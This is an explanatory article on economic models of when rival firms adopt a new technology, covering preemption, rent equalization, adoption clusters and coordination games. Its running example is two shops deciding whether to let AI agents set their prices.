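# Adopting a technology early because rivals are expected to

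## What does it mean to adopt a technology because rivals are expected to?

A firm sometimes adopts a new technology before it needs to because it expects its competitors to adopt it. When enough firms in an industry do this, they make the expectation come true. Economists have modelled the timing of such decisions since the early 1980s and have applied the models to newspaper presses, machine tools and hospital scanners. The same reasoning now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

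Two online shops might sell the same headphones to the same customers, with a manager at each shop setting prices by hand. Either owner could connect an AI agent to the shop's stock records and let it follow the other shop's prices and work out a response. The agent might only suggest a price, which the manager accepts or changes. If its price goes onto the website without anyone approving it, the owner has handed the pricing decision to the agent.

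Retailers differ in how much control over prices they give to algorithms. Financial Express' *AI gives kirana stores a pricing edge* (a kirana is a neighbourhood shop in India) describes a dried-fruit seller in Bengaluru whose AI agents suggest prices that beat online offers and still protect a fixed margin. At large Indian chains, head-office staff make and approve the prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) mentions a big e-commerce firm where algorithms set prices by default and people can only overrule them.

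Suppose neither headphone shop has yet lost a customer because it lacks an agent. Both owners could carry on as before, but each one's decision depends partly on a guess about what the other will do.

### What adoption costs, and what moving first is worth

A firm adopts a technology when it puts it into regular use, at a cost it cannot fully recover. For the shops, that cost includes connecting the agent to the billing software, training staff and tolerating mistakes in the first months. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, point out that a technology's benefits arrive gradually over its life, while most of the costs, especially the cost of learning, fall at the start. A firm that has incurred those costs has little reason to go back, so firms rarely abandon a new technology for an old one. For the same reason, a firm that has not yet adopted is choosing between adopting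 now and deciding later, and seldom has to refuse for good.

The share of the cost that an owner could get back varies considerably among AI agents. FashionUnited's *The Very Group turns to agentic AI to modernise retail pricing* reports that The Very Group, a British online retailer, signed a three-year partnership with the software company UiPath for its pricing system. Financial Express, by contrast, puts the typical price of retail pricing tools in India at a monthly subscription of 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. If a subscription makes up most of the cost, an owner who adopts too early can stop paying and lose little, so a wrong guess about the rival does less harm. Hall and Khan thought running fees were usually small compared with the initial outlay, but they wrote before businesses rented AI agents by the month.

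Letting an algorithm set prices also commits the firm to that algorithm for a time. As *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) explains, the algorithm sets prices until the firm updates it, and firms update their algorithms much less often than the algorithms change prices. A rival can therefore treat the choice of algorithm as settled and plan around it.

Waiting to adopt a technology has value because its cost usually falls, it improves, and other people's experience shows whether it works. Firms have often waited a very long time. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steel-making, in 1949, but the first major American producer didn't adopt it until 1964, according to Hoppe's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002). In 1968 only 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity used it. By 1980 the share was 80 per cent, which suggests that the furnace had been worth adopting.

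A first-mover advantage, by contrast, favors adopting early. It is the extra amount a firm earns by adopting before its rival (as the leader) rather than after it (as the follower). For new products, Hoppe lists several sources: buyers find it costly to switch, a product may become more useful as more people own it, large producers have lower costs, and buyers hesitate to try a second brand whose quality they do not know. A headphone customer who has found the cheaper shop and saved a card there may never check the other one.

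Owners can easily overrate this advantage. Golder and Tellis, whose work Hoppe reviews, studied fifty product markets and, unlike earlier researchers, included pioneers that had failed. Almost half of the pioneers had not survived, and late movers did better on average. But believing in the advantage is enough to make an owner hurry, even if it doesn't exist.

Because each owner's best choice may depend on the other's, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each firm, where no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. In a market that Normann and colleagues built for a laboratory experiment, for example, two sellers set whole-number prices for sixty buyers. Each buyer takes one unit from the cheaper seller and will pay at most 4. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the buyers.

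If both charge 3, each earns 90. A seller who cuts to 2 takes all sixty buyers and earns 120, so both charging 3 is not an equilibrium in a single round. If both charge 2, each earns 60, and a cut to 1 would also bring 60, so neither gains by changing price. Both charging 1 is also an equilibrium, as is both charging 0, where neither earns anything. The sellers and buyers are the same in each case, and where the sellers settle depends on what each expects of the other. Two owners deciding about AI agents can be in the same position, and can also settle on an outcome they both dislike.

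### Why firms end up with the same technology

A year later, say, both headphone shops have handed their prices to agents. That fact alone does not tell an observer why.

Perhaps each owner adopted the technology early because they expected the other to. Or one shop adopted it and took customers, and the other reacted, which required no forecast. The small Indian shops fit the second case. Technology had long given online platforms a pricing advantage, and shopkeepers adopted agents to counter discounts they could already see.

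One owner may also have copied the other out of respect for her judgement. If the owner across town knows more about software and has chosen an agent, agents are probably worth using. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, distinguish theories in which firms follow others who seem better informed from theories in which firms follow to keep level with a rival. A review by Balzano and Giachetti (2026) still uses both motives. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, which summarises an experiment by Cullen, Faia and colleagues with Italian firms, calls them the learning channel and the competition channel.

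In the remaining case, the technology spreads by selection, without any owner changing her mind. Shops without agents close or shrink, shops with agents grow, and after some years agents set most of the prices in the trade. Selection takes time and requires actual failures, whereas expectations about rivals can lead a firm to adopt before any firm has lost a sale. Selection can also remove early adopters, as it removed many of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis counted.

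In practice these reasons mix. An owner who expects selection to come may adopt out of fear of failing, even though no shop has failed. Sometimes none of the four applies. A tax break or a fall in price may lead both shops to adopt in the same month, without either considering the other.

*Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, a study of Japanese soft drinks, starts from the difficulty of telling why firms imitate one another. Japanese drinks makers often launch new products in bunches and duplicate one another's ranges, far more than American firms do. They could be imitating similar firms to soften rivalry or limit risk, or imitating others to avoid having to gather information themselves. Either motive would produce the same pattern, so counting launches cannot show which one explains it.

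### The test: would the firm adopt if its rivals did not?

An owner who has rivals in mind may be influenced by them in quite different ways. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research and development minus the profit it would earn if it did not. The same definition works for adoption. Both profits depend on what the rival does, so an owner's incentive to adopt depends on what she expects her rival to do. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, traced the outcome of a patent race between two firms to two forces, the profit incentive and the competitive threat. An owner can feel a strong competitive threat and still make the same decision she would have made because of the profit incentive alone.

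If the agent pays for itself by saving the manager's time, an owner will adopt it regardless of what the other shop does, even if she talks about the competition at every meeting. If the other owner is in the same position, and both would earn more if neither adopted, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Changing their expectations of each other would not help them, since neither was acting on those expectations.

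A different owner sees no gain in having the only shop with an agent, but thinks she would suffer from having the only shop without one. She adopts if she expects the other shop to, and otherwise keeps her manager. If both owners think this way, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching what they expect the other to do. If both adopt because each expects the other to, their expectations are self-fulfilling. In this case, a believable assurance that the other shop will hold back is enough to stop an owner from adopting.

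A third owner plans to adopt an agent in two years, when agents will be cheaper and better. She hears that the other shop is looking at agents and buys one this spring. Her expectation about the other shop changed only the date of her purchase. If she moved early so that the other shop would not get there first, economists call it preemption. If the other shop had assured her that it would not adopt, she would have waited the two years and then bought an agent anyway.

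These owners differ in whether and when they would adopt if they were sure their rivals would not. An owner who would still adopt on the same day is adopting unconditionally. If she would never adopt, her adoption depends entirely on expecting rivals to adopt. If she would adopt later, that expectation has brought her adoption forward by the time between the two dates.

To answer the question, the owner has to imagine a rival who stays out for a reason that gives her no information about agents, such as a contract that forbids them. If she imagines a rival who tried agents and found them useless, that discovery will make her hold back, and her answer will no longer be about rivalry.

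The question also doesn't separate fear from learning, because an owner who copies a better-informed rival would also hold back, or wait, without the rival's example. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether she would follow a shop in another country with different customers, since she could learn just as much from its choice but has nothing to fear from it.

"Never" also needs a time limit. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model of adoption timing, which Hoppe sets out, the cost of adoption falls towards zero, so any firm that gains anything from the technology eventually adopts it. But an owner who would adopt alone only in thirty years' time is, for her purposes, in the same position as one who never would.

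Nobody can directly observe whether a firm adopted early because it expected its rivals to adopt, since we see only what happened and not what the firm would have done otherwise. Schmidt-Dengler (2006) used a model to estimate the profits and costs behind American hospitals' decisions from data on when they bought MRI scanners. He then calculated what the hospitals would have done under different conditions, to separate the effect of hospitals taking one another's business from the effect of preemption. The results depend on how accurate the model is.

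Cullen and colleagues changed firms' beliefs directly. They told a random half of roughly 3,000 firms how many of their peers already used AI or robots, then compared the two halves' plans. This separates the effect of the belief from the effects of tax breaks and other shared causes. But most firms had guessed too low, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of raising their estimates, not of making them sure that they had no adopting rivals.

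### When a rival's adoption raises the gain, and when it lowers it

Expecting a rival to adopt a technology can lead a firm to adopt it when it otherwise would not, but this depends on how the rival's adoption changes the firm's own gain from adopting. Economists call the two firms' choices strategic complements if the rival's adoption raises that gain and strategic substitutes if it lowers it.

Telephones are a clear example of complements because, as Hall and Khan note, a telephone is worth more to its owner as more people have one. Pricing software can also be worth more to a firm when its rivals have it, because it can allow them all to charge customers more. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations that adopted such software. *Pricing with algorithms* reports that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*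 (2025) gives the rise as 28 per cent and adds that prices did not change at stations with a local monopoly. On margins alone, then, the two stations' adoption decisions are complements, although a station may have had other reasons to adopt, such as saving staff time. The extra margin may not last. In the model of *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how fast their algorithms learn, and prices can stay high for a long time but always fall to the competitive level eventually.

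In Reinganum's model, a rival's adoption hurts a firm but also reduces its incentive to adopt, so the two firms' adoptions are substitutes. The technology cuts production costs, and a firm earns most when it alone has adopted and least when only its rival has. The follower gains less from adopting than the leader did. One reason is that the follower has lost sales to the leader, so a lower cost per unit saves it less in total.

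Adoption can be self-fulfilling only if firms' adoptions are complements, because expecting rivals to adopt must raise a firm's gain from adopting from below the cost to above it. Preemption can also occur when adoptions are substitutes. Firms may still race because it is better to be the leader, and a firm that is certain to come second will then adopt later than it would with no rival.

Normann and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with a situation close to that of the headphone shops. In one version, participants could choose before each of five repeated games to let an algorithm set all their prices. When both sellers did so, the price stayed at 4, the best possible for the pair. Participants had seen how the algorithm performed, but they used it only 53 per cent of the time on average. After the first game, both sellers used it in only about a quarter of the markets, and just one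 seller did in about half. A seller facing the algorithm could earn just as much by charging 4 by hand, so a rival's adoption gave no strong reason to adopt it.

After each game, the experimenters also asked participants how likely it was that their opponent had used the algorithm. The average answer was 81 per cent when the opponent had used it and 38 per cent when the opponent had not. Participants answered after seeing the prices, so these figures measure how well they recognised the algorithm. The experimenters did not ask what participants had expected when they made their choice, and self-fulfilling adoption would depend on those expectations.

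## How does the fear of being second bring adoption forward?

Whether an owner gains by adopting before the other shop does depends on how much a leader earns, how much a follower loses, and how fast the cost of adopting falls. In an economists' model of two firms that includes these quantities, the outcome also depends heavily on whether each firm can change its plans after seeing what the other has done.

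### Two firms that fix their dates at the start

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) considers two firms that must each choose when to adopt a newly announced technology. A firm that waits may adopt more cheaply, but it forgoes profit in the meantime, and a rival that adopts first can earn a good deal at its expense.

In Hoppe's version of the model, each firm earns $P_0$ a year while neither has adopted. If only one has adopted, it earns $P_L$ and its rival earns $P_F$. Once both have adopted, each earns $P_2$. The model assumes that $P_L > P_2 > P_0 > P_F$, so, ignoring the cost of adoption, each firm earns more a year after both have adopted than before either did. It also assumes that $P_L - P_0 > P_2 - P_F$, which makes the two firms' adoptions strategic substitutes.

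The cost of adopting at date $t$ is $k(t)$. It starts so high that nobody adopts at once, and it falls towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the leader adopts at $T_1$ and the follower at $T_2$, their payoffs over all future time, in today's money, are

$$V_{\text{leader}} = \int_0^{T_1} P_0 e^{-rt}dt + \int_{T_1}^{T_2} P_L e^{-rt}dt + \int_{T_2}^{\infty} P_2 e^{-rt}dt - k(T_1)e^{-rT_1}$$

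$$V_{\text{follower}} = \int_0^{T_1} P_0 e^{-rt}dt + \int_{T_1}^{T_2} P_F e^{-rt}dt + \int_{T_2}^{\infty} P_2 e^{-rt}dt - k(T_2)e^{-rT_2}$$

The factor $e^{-rt}$ converts money received in year $t$ into today's money at the interest rate $r$. The three integrals add up profits from the years before anyone adopts, the years when only the leader has adopted, and the years after both have. The last term is the cost of adopting. The two formulas differ only in the profits from the middle period and in the date the firm pays.

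Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two headphone shops earns 4 a year if neither has adopted and 5 a year if both have. If only one has adopted, it earns 10 a year and its rival earns 3. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Adopting in year $t$ costs $100e^{-0.1t}$, which is 100 today, about 37 in ten years and about 14 in twenty.

Each year the follower delays, she gives up a profit increase of 2, from 3 to 5. In return, she saves a year's interest on the cost, at 10 per cent, and the cost itself falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Delay therefore saves her 20 per cent of the current cost per year. She adopts when that saving has fallen to 2, which happens when the cost reaches 10, in year 23.0.

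The leader uses the same rule with a larger gain. Adopting raises her profit by 6, from 4 to 10, so she stops waiting when 20 per cent of the cost equals 6. This happens in year 12.0, when the cost is 30.

The payoffs are values today. A unit of money is worth 0.3 today if it arrives in year 12.0 and 0.1 if it arrives in year 23.0. A profit of 4 a year for ever is worth 40 today, so the same profit for only the first 12.0 years is worth 40 × (1 − 0.3), or 28.

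| Value in today's money | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before anyone adopts | 28 | 28 |
| Profit while only the leader has adopted | 20 | 6 |
| Profit after both have adopted | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of adopting | −9 | −1 |
| Total | 44 | 38 |

The leader earns 6 more than the follower, although the shops are identical. The follower might like to change places, but Reinganum's model assumes precommitment, meaning that firms choose their dates at the start and keep to them whatever the rival does. If the follower moved to year 11, her rival would still adopt in year 12.0. She would pay the higher cost, have the market to herself for one year, and earn 33.9 instead of 38. Neither owner gains by changing only her own date, so the pair of dates is an equilibrium. The model does not determine which shop leads.

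In *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981), Reinganum extended the result to many firms. If the technology is worth less to a firm the more rivals already have it, firms adopt it one after another, even though they are identical and know exactly what it is worth. This remains true as the number of firms approaches infinity. An industry can therefore adopt a technology gradually even when no firm is slower or less informed than the others.

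### Two firms that can react to each other

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped the assumption that firms can commit to an adoption date in advance. In their model, each firm sees immediately whether the other has adopted and can revise its own plan.

In the example, this makes little difference to the follower. Her gain from adopting second is 2 a year whether the other shop moved in year 12 or in year 6, so her best date is still year 23.0. But it matters a great deal to an owner thinking of moving first. If she adopts in year 11, just ahead of a rival who had planned on year 12.0, the rival no longer gains by adopting in year 12.0 and waits until year 23.0. The early mover then has twelve years alone in the market instead of one, and earns 43.9 instead of 33.9.

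If one owner plans to adopt first in year 12.0, the other would earn more by adopting first in year 11 than the 38 it would earn by following. Knowing this, the first owner would rather adopt a little before year 11, and the same reasoning keeps moving the date earlier. The table gives what each would earn for different dates of the first adoption, with the follower always adopting in year 23.0.

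| First adoption in year | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| 10.0 | 43.5 | 37.3 |
| 8.0 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
| 6.0 | 37.8 | 35.5 |
| 5.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 4.0 | 30.3 | 34.3 |

As long as the leader earns more than the follower, someone wants to adopt earlier. This stops at year 5.1, because before then the cost is so high that an owner would rather adopt second. At that point leader and follower earn the same, which is called rent equalization. One shop adopts in year 5.1 at a cost of 60, twice what it would have paid in year 12.0, and the other follows in year 23.0.

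The exact date comes from setting the two payoffs equal. Let $x = e^{-0.1t}$ be today's value of a unit of money that arrives when the first shop adopts. The leader's payoff is then $35 + 60x - 100x^2$ and the follower's is $41 - 10x$. They are equal when $100x^2 - 70x + 6 = 0$, which gives $x = 0.6$, in year 5.1, or $x = 0.1$, in year 23.0, when both would adopt together anyway.

An owner who was sure the other shop would never adopt would also choose year 12.0, because she would gain the same 6 a year from adopting. The fear of being second therefore brings the first adoption forward by almost seven years. It also costs both shops money. Each ends with 35, but would have earned 40 if neither had ever adopted, and the follower would have earned 38 if the dates had been fixed.

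Hoppe notes that firms in such a race can each be worse off than if one of them could credibly promise not to preempt the other. In the example, even the firm that makes the promise gains. If one owner commits to waiting until year 23.0, the other shop leads in year 12.0, and the owner who waits earns 38 instead of 35. She loses nothing by giving up first place, because a race between the shops would have removed the advantage of being first.

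Both owners would do better by waiting until year 12.0, when the leader would earn 44 and the follower 38, both more than 35, but neither can count on the other to wait. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) divides time into short periods in which both firms decide at once, so that they may adopt together by accident. In the example, if both shops adopted in year 12.0, each would earn only 34. Steg's formula implies that each owner who had waited that long would then adopt with probability 0.6 in every short period. Adopting would give her 44 with probability 0.4 and 34 with probability 0.6, which averages 38, the same as the follower's payoff, so she would expect no gain from trying to lead. The owners would not get as far as year 12.0 anyway, because from year 5.1 onwards anyone who hesitates should expect the other to adopt almost immediately.

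Steg proved that as the periods get shorter, the only equilibrium in which both firms follow the same rule approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome, with each firm equally likely to lead. This supports a result that other economists had questioned. Tsay (2012) pointed out that Fudenberg and Tirole's stated assumptions do not guarantee that their preemption equilibrium exists, but the equilibrium does exist in the example, which meets Steg's conditions.

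The complete loss of the leader's advantage still depends on strong assumptions. Each firm must be able to see its rival adopt. Firms that cannot observe each other are in the same position as firms that have fixed their adoption dates (Smirnov and Wait, 2013, *Innovation in a generalized timing game*). A new hospital scanner is hard to hide, but an owner may not know whether a person or an agent sets the prices at a rival across town. Adoption must also happen in one step. Mills found in 1988 that when firms have to invest in stages, threatening to move first becomes costly and the winner can keep almost a monopolist's profit (cited in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014, *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*). An owner who has to connect the stock records, then train the staff, then let the agent set prices is closer to that case. Even a small doubt about whether the rival is able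 to adopt weakens the race.

### When two firms can also wait together

How early the first shop adopts depends on how much a sole adopter earns. Suppose that profit is 6.5 instead of 10, perhaps because few customers compare prices, and every other number stays the same. The follower's best date and payoff formula do not change. The leader's payoff becomes $38.5 + 25x - 100x^2$, which equals the follower's $41 - 10x$ when $x = 0.25$. The first shop now adopts in year 13.9, and each shop's payoff is 38.5.

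In another equilibrium, both shops wait and adopt together in year 30.0. Shops that adopt at the same moment each earn $40 + 10x - 100x^2$, which reaches its maximum of 40.25 in that year, when $x = 0.05$. If one owner adopted earlier, her best date would be year 20.8. The other shop would see this and adopt in year 23.0, leaving the early mover with 40.06, which is less than she would earn by waiting.

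Here the ability to react lets both owners wait, whereas in the earlier example it caused the race. If dates were fixed in advance, the other shop could not respond until year 30.0, so an owner who adopted alone in year 20.8 would earn 40.8, and joint adoption would collapse. Fudenberg and Tirole stress this contrast with Reinganum, whose firms fix their dates in advance and so must adopt at different times.

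With the original numbers, waiting together cannot work even if both shops can react. An owner who adopts first, in year 12.0, earns 44 rather than the 40.25 from waiting together, even though the other shop responds as soon as it pays to. The shops can either race or wait if a sole adopter's profit is 7 or less. Above 7, the most a leader can earn exceeds 40.25, so they can only race.

Year 30.0 is only one of many possible joint adoption dates. Smirnov and Wait show that a date can be an equilibrium if the leader and follower would earn the same then and the leader could not have earned more at any earlier date. In the example with 6.5, joint adoption has to bring each owner at least the 40.06 it could earn by adopting before the other, and any joint date from year 23.7 to year 30.0 does so. After year 30.0, delay lowers profits, so each owner would adopt without waiting for the other.

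Steg also found equilibria between racing and waiting. In these, the owners plan to adopt together at a late date, but from some earlier date each thinks there is a small chance that the other will adopt in the next instant. That chance is just large enough to make adopting now as good as waiting. In the example, such equilibria are worth between 38.5 and 40.06 to each owner, depending on that earlier date.

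The technology and the shops' costs don't determine whether the owners adopt in year 13.9 or in year 30.0. Fudenberg and Tirole argued that firms would settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, which in the example is joint adoption in year 30.0. This is reasonable if both owners understand the whole game and believe that the other does too. But an owner who expects the other shop to adopt at the first profitable opportunity cannot wait until year 30.0, because she would then be the follower. If both owners expect this of each other, their expectations prove correct, the first adoption comes about sixteen years earlier, and each gets 38.5 instead of 40.25.

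Waiting together also requires very fast reactions. Suppose a shop needs a month to notice and respond. An owner who adopts one month before year 30.0 has the market to herself for that month, which adds about 0.21 to her profit, while paying a month early costs her about 0.08. Because she gains about 0.13 by cheating, the other owner should plan to adopt earlier still, and the agreement fails. Steg showed that the late joint dates are not limits of equilibria in games with separate periods, however short the periods are. They return only if firms ignore sufficiently small gains. Real owners might well ignore a gain of 0.13, but then they are waiting out of habit or trust, not strict calculation.

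### More than two firms

With two shops, only one remains after the leader adopts, and it chooses its date alone. With three shops, the remaining two play their own timing game, which may have several outcomes, as the example with 6.5 did. The leader can be the only adopter for many years if the other two wait together, but only briefly if they race.

Undercutting equalizes rents when moving slightly earlier changes the leader's payoff only slightly. With three or more firms, as Smirnov and Wait note from Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, a firm's payoff can jump. If adopting a month earlier would start a race between the other two firms, no firm wants to do it, and the one that adopts on the original date can keep its advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole concluded that the threat of preemption equalizes payoffs between two firms, but not generally in industries with more firms.

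Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found a case in which all firms earn the same, however many there are. They assumed that a firm's profit before it adopts does not depend on how many others have adopted. This leaves one possible outcome after each adoption, so payoffs no longer jump. The assumption suits firms considering entering a new market, from which they earn nothing until they invest, but not the headphone shops, which lose existing customers when a rival adopts.

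Even in this simpler case, firms may adopt in clusters. Each adoption lowers the profit left for the next firm, which gives that firm a reason to wait. With two firms, this effect keeps the adoptions apart. With three, the two that have not yet adopted also race each other to avoid being last, and this race limits how long the first firm can be the only adopter.

In one of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's numerical cases, a firm earns 440 a year if it is the only adopter and 150 if all three firms have adopted. The table gives the adoption dates that follow from their equations for three values of the profit each firm earns when two have adopted.

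| Yearly profit with two adopters | First adoption | Second adoption | Third adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | year 10.5 | year 12.4 | year 15.9 |
| 280.2 | year 11.4 | year 11.4 | year 15.9 |
| 300 | year 11.0 | year 11.0 | year 15.9 |

When two adopters earn 300 each, second place is much better than third, and the race for it brings the second adoption forward to year 11.0. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to adopt before then. But even a firm that could earn 440 a year for ever would wait until year 11.4, because until then the cost is falling fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. So no firm pays extra to adopt early enough to be alone, and two firms adopt together. When two adopters earn only 240 each, the race for second place is weaker, and the first adopter can be alone for almost two years. In each row, all three firms earn the same.

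In general, a cluster of firms adopts at the same time when successive adopters' profits are close enough together. In a five-firm example, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler set each adopter's profit at 340 when one firm has adopted, 320 when two have, 280 when four have and 270 when all five have. If each adopter earns 300 when three have adopted, all five firms adopt at different times. If each earns 308, the second and third firms adopt together, and if each earns 316, the first three do.

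The first two rows of the table also show that a stronger race for second place can delay the first adoption. *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2006) calls this the accordion effect. In its model, where demand changes unpredictably, anything that delays the third firm gives the second firm longer in a market with only two active firms, so the second firm invests earlier. The leader then has less time alone in the market, so it invests later. With more firms the effect alternates, so a change that delays the first, third and fifth investors hastens the second and fourth.

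An extra rival does not always bring adoption forward. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's case with 440, 240 and 150, a firm without rivals would adopt in year 11.4. With one rival the first adoption comes in year 9.6, and with two it comes in year 10.5. Bouis and colleagues found the same ordering for one, two and three firms when the firms invest one after another. In a numerical example with more firms, each added firm continued to alternate between bringing the first investment forward and delaying it. In their model, someone who wanted a technology to start early would prefer an even number of competitors, although the number hardly matters when there are many firms. The first firm adopts sooner when it can expect a longer period alone in the market, and an additional rival can shorten that period.

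The number of firms matters more if the market has room for only some of them. Suppose ten firms could adopt a technology but only six could ever profit from it. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that firms then race to be the sixth adopter until that place is worth nothing. Since all firms earn the same in their model, the first five adopters gain nothing either.

Clusters of adoption are also hard to interpret. Several earlier studies, including some of banks adopting cash machines and grocery shops adopting checkout scanners, found that a firm became more likely to adopt once a rival had. They attributed this to benefits or information passing from one adopter to the next. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler showed that preemption can bunch adoptions together even when firms learn nothing from one another and each adoption makes the technology less profitable for the rest. Their model does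 not establish that banks or grocers were racing. Some apparent clusters may not even be real, because researchers often know only the year in which a firm adopted, so two firms that adopted eleven months apart can appear to have done so together.

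## When can the expectation of adoption bring adoption about?

In the race between the two headphone shops, the fear of being second changed only when the owners adopted an agent. An expectation can bring about an adoption that would otherwise never happen only if the owners' choices are strategic complements, meaning that one owner's adoption makes adopting more worthwhile for the other.

Reinganum excluded this case by assuming that the first firm to adopt gains more than the second. Hoppe notes that this assumption holds in a standard model where two firms choose how much to produce, and that firms would not adopt one after another without it.

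With some technologies, a firm gains both from adopting before its rivals and from its rivals adopting too. Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, give the example of firms setting up websites in the 1990s. An early firm could buy a good web address cheaply (business.com sold for 150,000 dollars in 1997), and it also gained from other firms' sites, which got customers used to buying online. In their model, two firms either race, so that one adopts early and the other later, or both wait and adopt together. The firms race more often than they would if they could cooperate, and the winner adopts too early.

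### A game that expectations decide

Suppose each headphone shop must decide this month, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep its manager setting prices or switch to an AI agent. The table gives invented yearly profits, with the owner's profit first and her rival's second.

| | Rival keeps people | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner keeps people** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **Owner hands over** | 9, 4 | 7, 7 |

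If only one owner hands over to an agent, the agent wins some customers, but in this example they don't quite cover its cost, so that owner earns 9 instead of 10. The other shop's human manager loses sales all day to a rival that changes its prices within minutes, and her shop earns only 4. If both shops have agents, the agents undercut each other and each shop earns 7.

An owner who is sure her rival will keep his manager should keep hers, since 10 is more than 9. If she is sure he will hand over, she should hand over too, since 7 is more than 4. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both owners keep their managers and one in which both hand over.

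Usually she is not sure. If she puts the chance that her rival hands over at $p$, she expects to earn $7p + 9(1-p)$ by handing over and $4p + 10(1-p)$ by keeping her manager. Handing over is better when

$$9 - 2p > 10 - 6p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

An owner can be 70 per cent confident that the other shop will keep its manager and still do better to hand over to an agent, because handing over needlessly costs her 1, while being caught without an agent costs her 3. A moderate suspicion is therefore enough to make her hand over. If both owners have that suspicion, both hand over and each earns 7. Their suspicions prove correct, although each would have kept her manager if she had trusted the other to do the same.

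Suppose instead that an owner who hands over alone earns 12, perhaps because the agent wins more customers, and that every other number stays the same. Handing over then brings her 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps people, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival hands over too. She gains $2 + p$ by handing over, which is positive whatever $p$ is, so her expectations no longer affect her choice. The shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they still end with 7 each.

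More generally, if a lone adopter earns $L$, an owner hands over when $p$ is above $(10-L)/(13-L)$. This threshold is 40 per cent when $L$ is 8, 25 per cent when it is 9, about 14 per cent when it is 9.5, and zero when it is 10. As agents improve and $L$ rises, owners may hand over on less and less suspicion that their rivals will, and eventually on none.

### How strongly a rival's choice must count

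When a lone adopter earns 12, the two shops' decisions are still strategic complements, because a shop gains 2 by adopting if its rival doesn't adopt and 3 if its rival does. But each shop gains by adopting whatever it expects its rival to do, so complementarity is not enough to make adoption self-fulfilling.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out how much complementarity is needed for several equilibria when each firm chooses an amount, such as the share of its decisions that it gives to agents. They were trying to explain unemployment and how an economy can get stuck at a low level of activity when everyone would prefer a higher one. In their model, an equilibrium is an amount that is best for each firm when all the others choose it too. There can be more than one equilibrium only if, somewhere in the range, a firm's best amount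 rises by at least one unit for each unit the others add, and even that does not guarantee it.

With a weaker response, expectations only magnify a change that has another cause. Suppose each owner hands over half a decision more for every extra decision the others hand over. Now suppose agents become cheaper, so that each owner would hand over 10 more decisions in every hundred if the others changed nothing. Because the others also hand over 10 more, each owner adds another 5, then 2.5, and so on, until each has handed over 20 more. Cooper and John call this a multiplier. Here, fear of rivals doubles the effect of the lower price.

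*Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) assumes this weaker kind of response for AI. Firms in its model invest more in AI when they expect others to, but by less than one for one, which, with one further condition, gives a single equilibrium. In the paper's field experiment, a firm that expected one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI planned to raise AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 points. The first figure is a share of firms and the second is a share of investment, so 0.57 does not show that the true response is below one.

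Cooper and John also distinguish how a firm's choice affects other firms' profits, which they call a spillover, from how it affects what those firms want to do. Most of their examples have positive spillovers, so every firm prefers the equilibrium with more activity. The headphone shops have negative spillovers, because an owner who hands over cuts her rival's profit from 10 to 4 if he keeps his manager, and from 9 to 7 if he has an agent. With negative spillovers, firms prefer the equilibrium with less activity.

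### How sellers can move expectations

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied technologies that become more valuable to each user as others adopt them. In their 1985 model, as Hoppe reports it, each firm may wait until more eager firms have adopted. For example, the most eager of ten shop owners might adopt on her own, the next once one shop had, the next once two had, and so on. Her move would then start a bandwagon that leads all ten to adopt. If she were slightly less eager and waited for one other shop to go first, none of the ten would adopt, even though the other nine owners were as eager as before.

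In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) also considered the installed base, the people who already use the old technology. When users can only switch gradually, the early switchers bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. This can hold back a better technology, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. But once the new technology wins, anyone still using the old one is stranded, a loss that the people who switched don't bear. The result can be excess momentum, where an industry switches although its users would have been better off staying. The owner who earns 4 with her manager while her rival has an agent is stranded in a similar way.

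Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, describes a model by other researchers in which a seller's announcement of a product that does not yet exist can decide which technology wins. Buyers correctly believe the announcement, and it leads some of them to put off buying the existing product. Levy's own model has two firms that sell the same product, one of which will later release an upgrade. Until shortly before the release, both sell at cost and split the buyers equally. In the last period before it, the products on sale are still identical and only buyers' expectations have changed, yet every buyer chooses the firm with the upcoming upgrade and pays a price above cost.

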